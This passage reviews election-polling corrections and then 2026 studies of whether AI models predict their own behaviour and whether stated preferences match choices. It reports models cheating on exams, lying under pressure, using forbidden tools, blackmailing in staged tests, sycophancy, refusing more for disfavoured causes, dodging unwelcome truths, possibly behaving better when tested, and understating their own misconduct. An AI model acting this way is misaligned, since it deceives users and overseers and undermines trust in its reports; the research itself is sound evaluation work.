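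### Whether polls have got worse

Will Jennings and Christopher Wlezien found that recent polling errors were in line with the historical record, although the American misses since 2016 gave many people the impression that polling was in decline. Their study, *Election polling errors across time and space* (2018), used more than 30,000 national polls from 351 general elections in 45 countries between 1942 and 2017. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues also found no consistent trend in shared error in the United States between 1998 and 2014, even though the share of people who answered Pew's surveys fell from 36 per cent in 1998 to 9 per cent in 2012.

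Neither study covers the elections since then, but the American figures for those years show no steady decline in accuracy either. The large errors of 2020 came between two accurate midterms, and polls did well in 2024. A few days before the 2026 vote, Dimock (2026) still held in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that polls had not got worse. But polls now depend more on their corrections. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that better demographic adjustment may have offset much of the damage from falling response rates, while doing little about uncertain turnout.

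### Weighting by past vote

Demographic weights cannot correct for nonresponse linked to vote choice, so many pollsters now weight their samples by past vote, as the USC poll did in 2016. *Weighting Polls on Party Affiliation and Past Vote* (Keeter and Kennedy, 2026) reports that almost 70 per cent of national polls in 2024 weighted by past vote or party affiliation, and that the practice has made polls modestly more accurate.

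Weighting by past vote works because most people vote for the same party each time. Pasek and colleagues tested it on raw data that pollsters had shared from 2024. Without weights, the samples overstated the Democratic lead by about 9 points on average. Demographic weights reduced this to about 5 points, and adding the 2020 vote reduced it to 3.4. A substantial error remained, partly because not all the same people voted in 2024 as in 2020.

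Pew Research Center long argued against political weighting but adopted past vote as a target in June 2025. *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote* explains that nonresponse used to vary from one election to the next, but since 2016 polls have repeatedly had too few Trump supporters, and a fixed correction suits a consistent error. Pew also asks most members of its panel about their vote immediately after an election and checks official records to see whether they voted, which avoids much of the memory error that makes the method risky in other polls. The change moved Pew's estimates by less than half a point on average because it was already weighting by party. Pew expects it may be able to drop the adjustment if polling errors become random again.

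Critics object that weighting polls by past vote can amount to assuming that the next electorate will resemble the last one. After the midterms, the journalist Neal Rothschild (2026) asked in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* whether pollsters' corrections for earlier misses had helped cause the new one. The Washington Post had warned in October that the corrections could cause a miss if many Trump voters stayed at home.

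Morris's figures show how large the effect could be. Among people who voted in both 2024 and 2026, 97 per cent of Harris's voters chose a Democrat for the House and 2 per cent a Republican. Among Trump's voters, the figures were 7 and 91 per cent. Harris's voters outnumbered Trump's by 5 points among the people who turned out, which puts the Democrats about 10 points ahead among those who voted in both years. A pollster who weighted the same answers to the 2024 result, in which Trump led by 1.5 points, would find a Democratic lead of about 4 points.

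This is an argument against weighting likely voters to the previous result, but not against weighting all adults to it and then estimating who will vote. Morris's poll used the second method, and the respondents who were sure to vote had about the right mix of past votes. Morris and Nir therefore defend past-vote weighting and blame the likely voter models. Their explanation seems to fit the evidence so far better, although a pollster who weights all adults to the right target can still misjudge who will vote.

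### Asking who will win

Another way to work around a poor sample is to ask people who they think will win, which draws on what they know about other voters. *Forecasting Elections: Voter Intentions versus Expectations* (2011), by David Rothschild and Justin Wolfers, compares this expectation question with the ordinary question about how people will vote, using American election surveys going back to 1952. In the 77 state contests where the two questions predicted different winners, the expectation question was right 60 times.

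Rothschild and Wolfers attribute this to what people know about how their friends, relatives and colleagues will vote. They estimate from their model that each answer about who will win contains about as much information as a poll of twenty friends. Suppose a candidate has 52 per cent of the vote and everyone guesses the winner by looking at twenty randomly chosen voters. About 57 per cent of people will then expect the candidate to win. In a poll of 100 people, chance typically moves either percentage by 5 points. Such a poll would therefore put the right candidate ahead about two times in three if it asked people how they will vote, and more than nine times in ten if it asked who they expect to win.

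Forecasters have to use past elections to convert the percentage of people who expect a candidate to win into a share of the vote, much as market researchers convert purchase intentions into sales forecasts. In the example, if 57 per cent expect the candidate to win, the forecast is 52 per cent of the vote.

A respondent's friends are not a random sample of voters, and people also form expectations from the news. If everyone has read the same misleading polls, asking more people will not remove the error, so an expectation question is least useful as a check on the polls when the polls have shaped what people expect. Expectations were wrong twice in 2016, when most Americans expected Clinton to become president and more Britons expected their country to stay in the European Union than to leave. Clinton won the popular vote, but respondents had been asked who would win the election.

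### Asking how friends will vote

A social-circle question asks what percentage of the respondent's friends, family and other contacts will vote for each candidate. It uses what people know about those around them without asking them to predict a national result. In *Asking about social circles improves election predictions* (2018), the psychologist Mirta Galesic and colleagues found that it gave better predictions than questions about people's own votes in the American presidential election of 2016 and the French one of 2017. In the United States, it did so both nationally and for individual states. The answers also helped explain why some people changed their minds late in the campaign. They may have moved towards the views of those around them.

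The method can reduce the effect of an unrepresentative sample, as another example shows. Suppose that voters are evenly split between A and B, but 55 per cent of the sample supports A. On average, 70 per cent of the contacts of A's supporters also support A, compared with 30 per cent of the contacts of B's supporters. The average answer to the social-circle question is

0.55 × 70 + 0.45 × 30 = 52 per cent for A.

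The error falls from 5 points to 2. It would disappear if people's contacts were split between the parties in the same proportions as the country, and it would remain at 5 if everyone knew only people who agreed with them. The question therefore helps least where supporters of different parties have little contact with each other. It can also create a new error if one side's supporters have more contacts or talk more openly about their choice.

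The social-circle question did well again in the USC panel of 2020, but researchers have tried it in far fewer elections than the expectation question. Its known successes are also mostly in contests where the ordinary question had a large error. If a sample is already representative, asking about friends may make the forecast worse, because respondents are partly guessing how their friends will vote.

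## A 2026 test of whether AI models can predict their own behaviour

In September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar reported that asking an AI language model what it would do predicted its behaviour no better than asking it what capable AI agents in general would do. Similarly, a pollster with a poor sample can sometimes learn more by asking people how their friends will vote than by asking how they will vote themselves.

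Earlier studies had compared models' stated values and preferences with their behaviour, and some found agreement while others found a gap. None also forecast the behaviour without using the model's own answers. Without such a forecast for comparison, a researcher cannot tell whether a model's correct answer reflects something about that model or only a general idea of how AI assistants behave.

### How the test worked

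Blandfort and Pawar used nine evaluations. Two have the model handle an airline's customer service and record whether it breaks the airline's rules or passes the customer to a human. Others test for demographic bias, cheating for points in an exam, lying under pressure, use of forbidden tools, and blackmail or worse in staged scenarios. One counts correct exam answers. The last tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong.

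Each evaluation measures the model's rate of a behaviour in several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, a condition is one of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The model answers 20 questions in the subject, and whenever it is right, a simulated user insists that another option is correct. The rate is the share of right answers the model then abandons.

A prediction method has to estimate this rate for every subject. For a direct self-report, the researchers described the situation and asked the model in how many cases out of 100 it would change its answer. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the twelve entries, answered 0 for every subject. The researchers also showed Llama the actual exam questions and the user's objections, asked for a prediction on each, and averaged the predictions by subject. These averages had a correlation of +0.20 with Llama's measured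 rates. The average measured rate of the other models, which a forecaster can calculate without querying Llama, had a correlation of +0.37.

The study covered nine models from six labs. Six were small or mid-sized. The other three were frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each run with and without step-by-step reasoning, which brought the number of entries to twelve. Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen prediction methods.

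Blandfort and Pawar's main score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions, which measures discrimination. Predictions that are always half the measured rate are far too low but still have a correlation of 1. Predictions of 0 for every subject don't distinguish the subjects, so Blandfort and Pawar scored their correlation as zero. They also calculated the average bias, which is part of calibration.

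Measured rates contain chance error too. If a model's true rate in a subject is 30 per cent, a 20-question test will typically be off by about 10 points, so even a perfect forecaster would not reach a correlation of 1. The researchers therefore estimated the highest attainable correlation, or noise ceiling, for each model on each evaluation. They dropped the combinations where noise made up more than half of the variation in measured rates.

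The researchers tuned the wording and settings on one set of conditions and then kept them fixed, to avoid choosing the methods that happened to look best. They also wrote down thirteen expected outcomes before scoring the remaining conditions once. Nine matched the results, one matched partly and three did not.

### What the answers predicted

The table gives the average correlation over all the models and evaluations that could be scored. A bias of −0.19 means the predicted rates were 19 percentage points too low on average.

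| Basis of the prediction | Correlation | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Description: the model on itself | +0.04 | −0.19 |
| Description: the model on AI agents in general | +0.16 | −0.07 |
| The model's measured record: the model on itself | +0.19 | not scored |
| The same record: a different model's forecast | +0.28 | not scored |
| Exact test items: the model on itself | +0.24 | −0.09 |
| Exact test items: the model on AI agents in general | +0.28 | −0.02 |
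| Exact test items: other models on themselves | +0.35 | −0.08 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 | −0.01 |

A correlation of .24 accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation between conditions, and one of .53 for about 28 per cent. Direct self-reports were therefore almost useless for predicting where a model would behave worse, and only moderately useful when the model saw the exact items. A paired comparison, which asks the model in which of two situations it would be more likely to act, reached +0.22 from descriptions alone.

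Models also made better predictions when they could read their own measured rates from other conditions. But Claude Sonnet 4, which was not one of the twelve entries, predicted their behaviour better from the same records. It might have been better at interpreting the records, so Blandfort and Pawar had the six smaller models read one another's records as well as their own. The average correlation was +0.24 when a model read its own record and +0.25 when it read another model's. The useful information was therefore in the records, and other models could use it about as well.

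### Whose behaviour the answers describe

The generic-agent question changes only the subject, from "you" to "capable AI agents in general". If a model's answers drew on knowledge of its own tendencies, this change should make them less accurate. But when models were shown the exact items, the generic answers were slightly more accurate. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 0.10 in favour of the generic answers to 0.03 against them.

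The description still addressed the model as "you", so the model might have answered the generic question by working out its own response. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the description and the question in the third person. In this smaller test, every version that used the exact items had a correlation between +0.32 and +0.38, and none was clearly better than another.

The comparison with other models' answers is another test of the same idea. If GPT-5.5's answers about itself predict Llama's behaviour as well as Llama's own answers do, Llama's answers contain no special information about Llama. The other models' averaged answers did better than a model's own, with a correlation of +0.35 compared with +0.24. Some of this lead probably comes from averaging, which reduces the chance errors of individual models just as it does for individual polls. A fairer comparison is to score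 each model's answers separately against every model's behaviour. The correlation was +0.27 with the answering model's own behaviour and +0.25 with the other models' behaviour.

The other models' measured behaviour is an outside baseline, like last year's sales in a purchase forecast. Self-prediction could be useful without beating this baseline if it adds information the baseline lacks. Direct self-reports added nothing detectable. Self-predictions from the exact items correlated at +0.12 (interval +0.05 to +0.20) with the variation that the baseline left unexplained. This is the study's best evidence for some self-knowledge, but it is weak because a model that is good at judging test items would produce the same result.

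### How much there was to know

A model can have self-knowledge that helps a forecaster only where its behaviour differs from that of other models. Let *r* be the correlation between a model's measured rates and the average of the others, and *c* the noise ceiling. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the model-specific share of the measurable variation as

1 − (*r*/*c*)².

If *r* is .6 and *c* is .9, the share is 1 − (2/3)², or 56 per cent. The figure is an upper limit on what a model could report about itself, and it depends on which other models are in the comparison.

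The share was only about 4 per cent for exam accuracy, because all the models found the same subjects hard, and about 10 per cent for cheating in the exam. Failing to find self-knowledge in these two evaluations is therefore weak evidence that the models lack it. The share was highest, at about 97 per cent, for breaking the airline's rules, so a failure there should be the most informative. But that evaluation had only seven test conditions, and its "exact items" showed the model just the opening of a long conversation. Poor predictions there may reflect how hard it was to foresee the rest of the conversation.

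Demographic bias is a better test because about three-quarters of the measurable variation was model-specific, there were 33 test conditions, and the model could see everything that defined the case. It had to predict how much more or less often it would approve a loan, a job or parole for one kind of applicant than for another. Self-predictions and answers about AI agents in general each had a correlation of +0.26 with behaviour, but self-predictions did add a little to the outside baseline here (+0.15).

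The outside baseline fails where models differ most. For the airline's rules, its correlation with behaviour was −0.09, so an airline could not have used measurements of other models to predict when its own system would break the rules. Another method is to write new scenarios of the same kind and observe what the model does. Its correlation with behaviour was only +0.14 over all nine evaluations, but in the staged blackmail scenarios it was the best method, at +0.56. Self-predictions reached only +0.18 there, even when the model could see the full scenario.

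### A bias in the model's favour

The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more favourable answer than it gave about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, direct self-reports were 15 percentage points lower than the same model's answers about AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when the model was given the exact items. On the exam, where a high rate is good, self-reports were 7 points higher than the generic answers when the model had only a description.

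The question asks for a frequency, as a probability question does, but many models replied as if it had asked for their policy. In a test of the phrasing, 72 per cent of individual self-reports were exactly 0, compared with 49 per cent when only the subject of the question changed. Describing the misconduct more explicitly made this worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average answer about cheating in the exam fell from 75 per cent to 0 when the question stated that cheating meant picking a wrong answer for points.

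Blandfort and Pawar recommend the generic-agent question as less biased than self-reports. This is true on average, but partly because its overestimates and underestimates cancel out. From a description alone, the generic answers overstated cheating by 31 points, while the self-reports understated it by only 2. Ignoring direction, the typical error was slightly larger for the generic question than for self-reports, at 0.27 compared with 0.25 from descriptions and 0.24 compared with 0.23 from the exact items. The generic question is still the better choice for avoiding false reassurance, but it does not give more accurate rates.

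Survey researchers use list experiments to ask about things people are reluctant to admit. Half the sample sees a list of, say, four harmless activities, and the other half sees the same list with a sensitive one added. Respondents say only how many of the activities they have done, so nobody has to admit directly to the sensitive one. If the average is 2.0 for the first group and 2.3 for the second, about 30 per cent of people have done the sensitive activity.

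Blandfort and Pawar ran list experiments on the six smaller models in four evaluations, with 100 runs per condition. The estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour (interval −0.09 to +0.10). If the models had accurate information about themselves that direct questions suppressed, the lists should have recovered some of it. However, list experiments work on people because they remove the fear of exposure, and a language model's answers may not depend on anything like that fear. Blandfort and Pawar accept that they cannot fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

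Changing the tone of the question helped once. Llama 4 Maverick's answers about forbidden tools reached a correlation of +0.47 when the question was written in slang and included the claim that models do this all the time. The same wording did not help with the other models.

### Frontier models and the limits of the tests

The frontier models' self-reports were not clearly more accurate than the smaller models'. The difference in correlation was +0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17. Blandfort and Pawar had hoped to show that any improvement was smaller than 0.05, but they had too little data. An improvement of 0.17 would be large compared with the +0.04 that self-reports achieved overall, so the result does not show that self-knowledge stays the same as models improve.

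Reasoning helped two of the three frontier models predict their own behaviour from the exact items. It also improved their answers about AI agents in general, which suggests that it made them better at analysing the items.

The comparison between frontier and smaller models covers only the four evaluations based on short text exchanges. Long tasks with tools are expensive to run, and some frontier models never misbehaved in them. GPT-5.5, for example, did not use a forbidden tool in any test condition, with or without reasoning. The researchers had to drop such cases because there is no pattern to predict when every rate is zero. The study therefore provides the least evidence about the best-behaved models on long tasks with tools, where developers most need forecasts.

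A model may also show a rate of zero because it recognises the test and behaves better than it would in real use. Blandfort and Pawar had no way to detect this. If it happened, a self-report of 0 per cent could match the test result and still be wrong about real use.

All nine evaluations are public, so the models may have seen them in training. That should make prediction easier, so it cannot explain why the predictions were so poor.

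### Training a model to predict itself

A language model's usual training doesn't reward it for tracking its own habits. Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach four models to do this by fine-tuning them, or training the finished models further on a small set of examples. Each example showed several yes-or-no questions of one kind and the percentage to which the model being trained had answered yes. They then tested the models on new kinds of questions. The quantity to be predicted was how much more often a model endorsed a behaviour when endorsing it meant saying yes than when it meant saying no.

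All four models predicted their behaviour better after the training. The correlation between DeepSeek V4 Flash's predictions and its behaviour rose from −0.17 to about +0.7, and Gemma 4's rose from +0.76 to +0.95. But the training also changed the behaviour. The quantity being predicted moved by only about 0.04 to 0.05 on average in DeepSeek and Gemma, but by 0.27 in Llama 3.3, so Llama's new predictions partly described its behaviour before the training. Asking people what they intend to do can also change what they do, though here the training caused the change. A developer would have to measure the retrained model's behaviour again before relying on its predictions.

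Some of the apparent gains did not come from self-knowledge. After training, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its demographic bias rose by 0.41. The outside baseline, which uses none of Gemma's answers, also improved by 0.12, because training had made Gemma's behaviour more like that of other models. Self-knowledge can therefore account for at most 0.29 of the rise. The gain did not carry over to sycophancy, where the correlation for Gemma's self-reports fell from −0.11 to −0.34.

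### Earlier evidence for privileged access

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues had reported more favourable results in *Looking Inward*. They fine-tuned each model to predict properties of its own response to a prompt, such as the second word, and compared it with a second model trained on the same record of the first one's behaviour. If the first model still predicts itself better, it may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider lacks. Binder and colleagues concluded that their models had such access.

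Binder's study had models predict a single response to a single prompt, whereas Blandfort and Pawar had them predict a rate across many situations. A person may likewise know how she would answer a particular question without knowing how often she gives way in arguments. To see whether training on single responses also improves predictions of rates, Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's kind of training with 30,000 examples. Llama 3.3's accuracy on single responses rose from 46 to 74 per cent, where always guessing the most common answer would have scored 43. The correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour in the nine-evaluation study's tests barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. Three other models showed the same pattern.

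Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that a model computes the properties of its next response while processing the prompt, so training only has to teach it to report them. But while answering a single prompt, the model does not compute how often it behaves in a certain way across many prompts. Training could then teach it particular facts about its habits, but not a general ability to report its habits.

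Binder's results and Blandfort and Pawar's can therefore both be right. A separate dispute is whether the earlier evidence shows privileged access. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model's advantage over another in predicting its own behaviour may come from other differences between the two, such as their training data.

No reply to Blandfort and Pawar seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but two studies from the month before theirs ran versions of Binder's comparison. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They trained each model on data about itself and on data about the other. Each model's predictions about itself were only as accurate as the other model's predictions about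 it. A difference in general ability is unlikely to have hidden a real advantage in self-prediction, because it would have hidden the advantage for the weaker model and exaggerated it for the stronger one.

The second study, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), tested the same kind of prediction alongside several others. In one example, a short misleading statement changed GPT-5.5's answer to a school maths problem from 623 to 622 in nine trials out of ten. When shown both versions, GPT-5.5 predicted that its answer would stay the same. Training improved such predictions, but Qwen could still predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. In another pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, Zeng and colleagues found that a model had an advantage in predicting itself on one of the tasks. All the models in these comparisons were small, so larger ones could still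 have privileged access to their single responses.

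## When an AI model's stated preferences match its choices

Whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would do something, other researchers in 2026 asked models what they prefer, value or intend, and compared the answers with what the models then chose. The results range from almost perfect agreement to none. Much of the difference comes from what each team counted as a choice and whether the choice had consequences.

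### Advice and effort

The closest agreement between stated preferences and choices comes from a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models which recipient they preferred in each of the 2,556 pairs that can be formed from 72 possible donation recipients. In separate queries, they asked which of the two a user should donate to. The rank correlation between preferences and advice, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was between .94 and .98. When the models divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlation between preferences and allocations was between .80 and .91.

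The models could not have copied their earlier answers, because each query started afresh. But the two questions are almost paraphrases of each other, so a model that names one recipient as its favourite will probably recommend the same one. Although the user was simulated and nobody donated anything, these models give advice in ordinary use, so the advice is a real sample of their behaviour.

Less obviously, a model's preferences also affect how often it refuses requests. The models often declined to choose for the user, so the researchers repeated each request up to 100 times until they got an answer. Requests involving a model's less preferred recipients took more attempts, with rank correlations between .57 and .83. The prompts didn't tell the models to act on their preferences, so a real user asking about a cause the model prefers less might be refused more often without knowing why.

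Preferences had little effect on how well the models did their tasks. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would win money for a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. For one of the two models that improved, accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks with tools, but they tested only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect.

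In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested the same idea on written work. Seven models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries. Rankings fitted to these choices correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that if its entry won, the sponsor would fund an outcome from near the top or near the bottom of the model's own ranking.

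AI judges that could not see the promise preferred the entry written for the favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 48.7 to 53.6). When the researchers instead added a plea to do well, the judges preferred the resulting entry 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could produce better work and the judges could recognise it. Entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries that had no cause attached. Statements about consequences therefore did affect the writing, which is evidence against the explanation that the models ignored the promise because they did not believe it.

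### Questions about a specific behaviour

In people, broad personality traits predict particular actions poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed .20, while intentions to perform a specific action correlate with that action at about .47. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this also holds for 11 language models. It took its specific questions from the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an action from a person's intention, attitude, and sense of social pressure and control, and its broad questions from a standard questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits, such as agreeableness and openness.

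The models then did four tasks. The first was a card game that measured risk-taking, and the second measured sycophancy by putting the model under social pressure. The third, labelled honesty, measured how reliably the model stated and updated its confidence in its answers. The fourth was a word-sorting test of implicit bias. The researchers ran each model in 54 variants that differed in system prompt, sampling settings and the policy the questions described. The correlations across these variants show whether a model behaves differently when it states a different intention.

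| Task | Questions and task in one conversation | In separate conversations | Stability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +.67 | +.53 | +.45 |
| Sycophancy | +.47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Card game | +.22 | +.12 | +.41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | +.98 |

In a single conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated with behaviour on the first three tasks at an average of .40, close to the human figure. Correlations for the Big Five questions never exceeded .07 on those tasks.

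The last column gives the correlation between a model's behaviour in the first arrangement and its behaviour in the second. For sycophancy it is about zero, although the models' answers about sycophancy stayed fairly stable (.59). Including the questions in the conversation evidently changed how the models responded to pressure. Similarly, asking people about their intentions in a purchase survey can strengthen the correlation between intention and behaviour. Developers who want to predict behaviour in use should rely on the separate conversations, because users will not begin by giving the model a questionnaire.

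For implicit bias, the correlation was stable but negative. The more strongly a model said it intended to sort words without bias, the more stereotyped its sorting was. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this because of research on people who try hard to suppress a bias. A forecaster could still use a reliable negative correlation, but would have to measure it first.

The models also differed widely. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation when the conversations were separate, while Qwen 235B's correlation fell from +.72 to −.14. Assigning each model a series of detailed personas made its answers more consistent from one conversation to the next, but did not restore the link with behaviour in any of the nine models that had failed to show it.

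### Comparisons between models

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether people choosing between models can use self-reports to find the most cautious or most long-winded one. Self-reports may have failed to predict behaviour in earlier studies because the questionnaires were designed for people, so Contreras wrote 300 questions about habits typical of language models, such as adding unrequested disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times, and the answers grouped into five consistent traits. The models also responded to 20 everyday prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses for the same traits.

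The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was .09, with an interval from −.07 to .18. The correlation for guardedness was −.14, although people rated that trait more reliably than any other. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly above average. The highest correlation was .40, for verbosity. With only 25 models, the correlation for a single trait has a standard error of about .2, so the individual figures are rough. The average is precise enough to rule out a moderate link overall.

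The result also depended on who judged the behaviour. For responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, models' self-reports correlated at .53 with AI judges' ratings and at .18 with human ratings. The difference was barely statistically significant. If it is real, a researcher who used only AI judges would conclude that models describe their own helpfulness quite well.

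Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, used statements that corresponded more closely to the behaviour they tested. They rewrote items from psychological questionnaires as statements about the advice a model gives, then turned each statement into situational judgment tests, which are realistic scenarios with two opposing courses of action. In one, a user has five minutes to book a bargain trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. The 25 models rated how much they agreed with the statements and separately advised the users, with instructions to recommend a single action.

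All the models rated themselves in the lower half of a seven-point scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because the researchers avoided cases with an obviously right answer by using only scenarios in which fewer than 70 per cent of human annotators agreed. Between 30 and 70 per cent of annotators therefore chose the impulsive action in each scenario, so a model that chose it 55 per cent of the time may be no more impulsive than they are. There is also no rule for converting a rating of 3 out of 7 into a percentage of impulsive choices.

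The better evidence is that the models' self-ratings often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait in their advice. This doesn't contradict the donation results, because Slama and colleagues compared options within one model. Similarly, a shopper may know which of two cars she prefers without knowing whether she is more impulsive than other shoppers.

### How the answer format changes the result

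Most of these studies made the models choose, but Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, examined what happens when models can decline. They tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. To get the models' stated rankings, they asked which of two values should take priority when they conflict. To rank the values by the models' choices, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which the model plays an AI system and picks one of two actions. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for the values behind the other.

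They compared the two rankings under three combinations of answer options.

| Stated question | Dilemmas | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | Two options | Varied widely; about .2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Two options, "equal" or "depends" | Two options | Much higher; about .7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Two options, "equal" or "depends" | Two options, "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

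When a model has no real priority between two values but must pick one, its answer may depend on the wording or the order of the values, which adds noise to the ranking. If the model can answer "depends", it usually does. Mahajan and colleagues exclude those answers and rank each value by how often it wins the remaining comparisons.

Leaving out neutral answers also changes what the ranking measures. In this study each value appeared in 150 comparisons. Suppose a model has a firm view in 50 of the comparisons involving truthfulness and favours truthfulness in 45 of them. For privacy, it has a firm view in 120 and favours privacy in 84. Counting only firm views, truthfulness ranks higher, with 90% against 70% for privacy. If the model must also answer where it has no view, and those answers are equally likely to go either way, privacy ranks higher, with 99 wins on average against 95 for truthfulness.

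| Value | Wins when forced to choose | Wins when neutral answers are dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | (45 + 50) / 150 = 63% | 45 / 50 = 90% |
| Privacy | (84 + 15) / 150 = 66% | 84 / 120 = 70% |

Privacy ranks higher in the first column and truthfulness in the second, although the model's views are the same. The second column covers only the cases where the model takes a side, and shows how often each value wins in them. Llama's correlation of .7 therefore measures how well its firm priorities match its forced choices. A forecast of all of a model's behaviour must also include the undecided cases. Juster likewise could not have ignored the households that answered "don't know", because they made 10 of the 67 car purchases.

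The low correlations in the third set-up do not prove that the models contradict themselves either. Between 48 and 100 per cent of a model's answers to the stated questions were neutral, and some small Mistral models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas. A model that takes a side in 3 per cent of the dilemmas leaves only 90 choices from which to rank 16 values. A model that answers "depends" to both the question and the dilemma is consistent, but the calculation discards both answers. A better measure would include neutral answers and check whether neutral answers to the questions coincide with neutral answers to the dilemmas. Mahajan and colleagues also recommend modelling neutrality instead of discarding it.

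The rise from .2 to .7 may not come entirely from the new options, because the researchers also replaced the original questions with five more uniform wordings. The answer format did affect whether more capable models had higher correlations. They did when only the stated question allowed neutral answers, but the other two set-ups showed no clear relationship with capability. Format mattered in a similar way when Contreras tested the same habits in 25 models with both agreement ratings and multiple-choice scenarios. The models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated.

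Mahajan and colleagues placed each model's own ranking of its priorities in its instructions and told it to follow that order. The correlation between stated priorities and choices rose modestly for a few models but fell for many others, including all the Claude models.

### Hypothetical and carried-out choices

A model's answer to one of these dilemmas has no consequences. Economists use the term revealed preference for a preference inferred from what people choose when they have to live with the result. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that some AI researchers apply the term to hypothetical choices that are only described in more detail. Their example is a 2025 study in which Gu, Wang and Han asked models whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then told them they controlled a trolley heading towards five people. The second question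 is more vivid but still hypothetical. A difference between the two answers shows that detail affects what a model says, but it isn't evidence that the model fails to act on its stated preferences.

Adding detail can also change the decision itself. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) compares abstract gambles with realistic ones, such as whether to plant an experimental drought-resistant crop. The paper notes that the right amount of caution may vary by field, so a model could take more risks when gambling for points than when deciding about crops without being inconsistent. It does not settle what it would mean for a model to treat a task as real.

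Wang and colleagues instead made 20 models do whatever they chose. In the first experiment, a model chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long, such as sorting 20 words or 40, and then had to complete the version it chose. In the second, it picked which of two questions to answer. In the third, it picked one of two professional assignments and started work. The researchers cut off responses in the third experiment early to save money, but did not tell the models beforehand.

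| Study | What the model stated | What the researchers observed | What followed from the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slama and colleagues | Preferred recipients | Advice, refusals and accuracy | Advice to a simulated user; no donations |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Preferred outcomes | Quality of writing | Finished work, but no funding |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | Intentions and traits | Conduct in games and tests | The model did the task, with nothing at stake |
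| Contreras | Its own habits | Responses to everyday prompts | Ordinary responses, but no real user |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | The advice it tends to give | Advice in scenarios | Advice to an invented user |
| Mahajan and colleagues | Priorities among values | Choices in dilemmas | Nothing |
| Wang and colleagues | Nothing separate from the choice | Choice of task | The model had to do the task |

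The models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as writing crossword clues, even when the tedious and creative responses were the same length. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, picking the other question an estimated 86 per cent or so of the time when other features were equal. Several models tended to pick the option in a particular position, but the researchers estimated this bias and removed it from the preference scores.

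Wang and colleagues argue that the choice has a real consequence for the model because it then has to do the work. But a model probably has nothing to lose by sorting 40 words instead of 20. The design's more practical advantage is that the choice is itself the behaviour a user would care about. A model that picks the shorter list sorts half as many words, whatever it believes about the situation.

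However, the researchers did not ask the models which tasks they preferred, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would have admitted to avoiding tedious work or unwelcome truths. To test both stated preferences and choices, researchers would ask the models what they prefer in one conversation and, in another, have them choose a task that they then have to do.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to that design, using games in which choices determine the payoffs. It compares the outcome of each game's final round, when there is no later move to plan for, with a prediction based on the model's answers to separate preference questions. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much the model itself would earn. For the other player's earnings and for the environment, the error varied by game and model.

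### Separate internal directions

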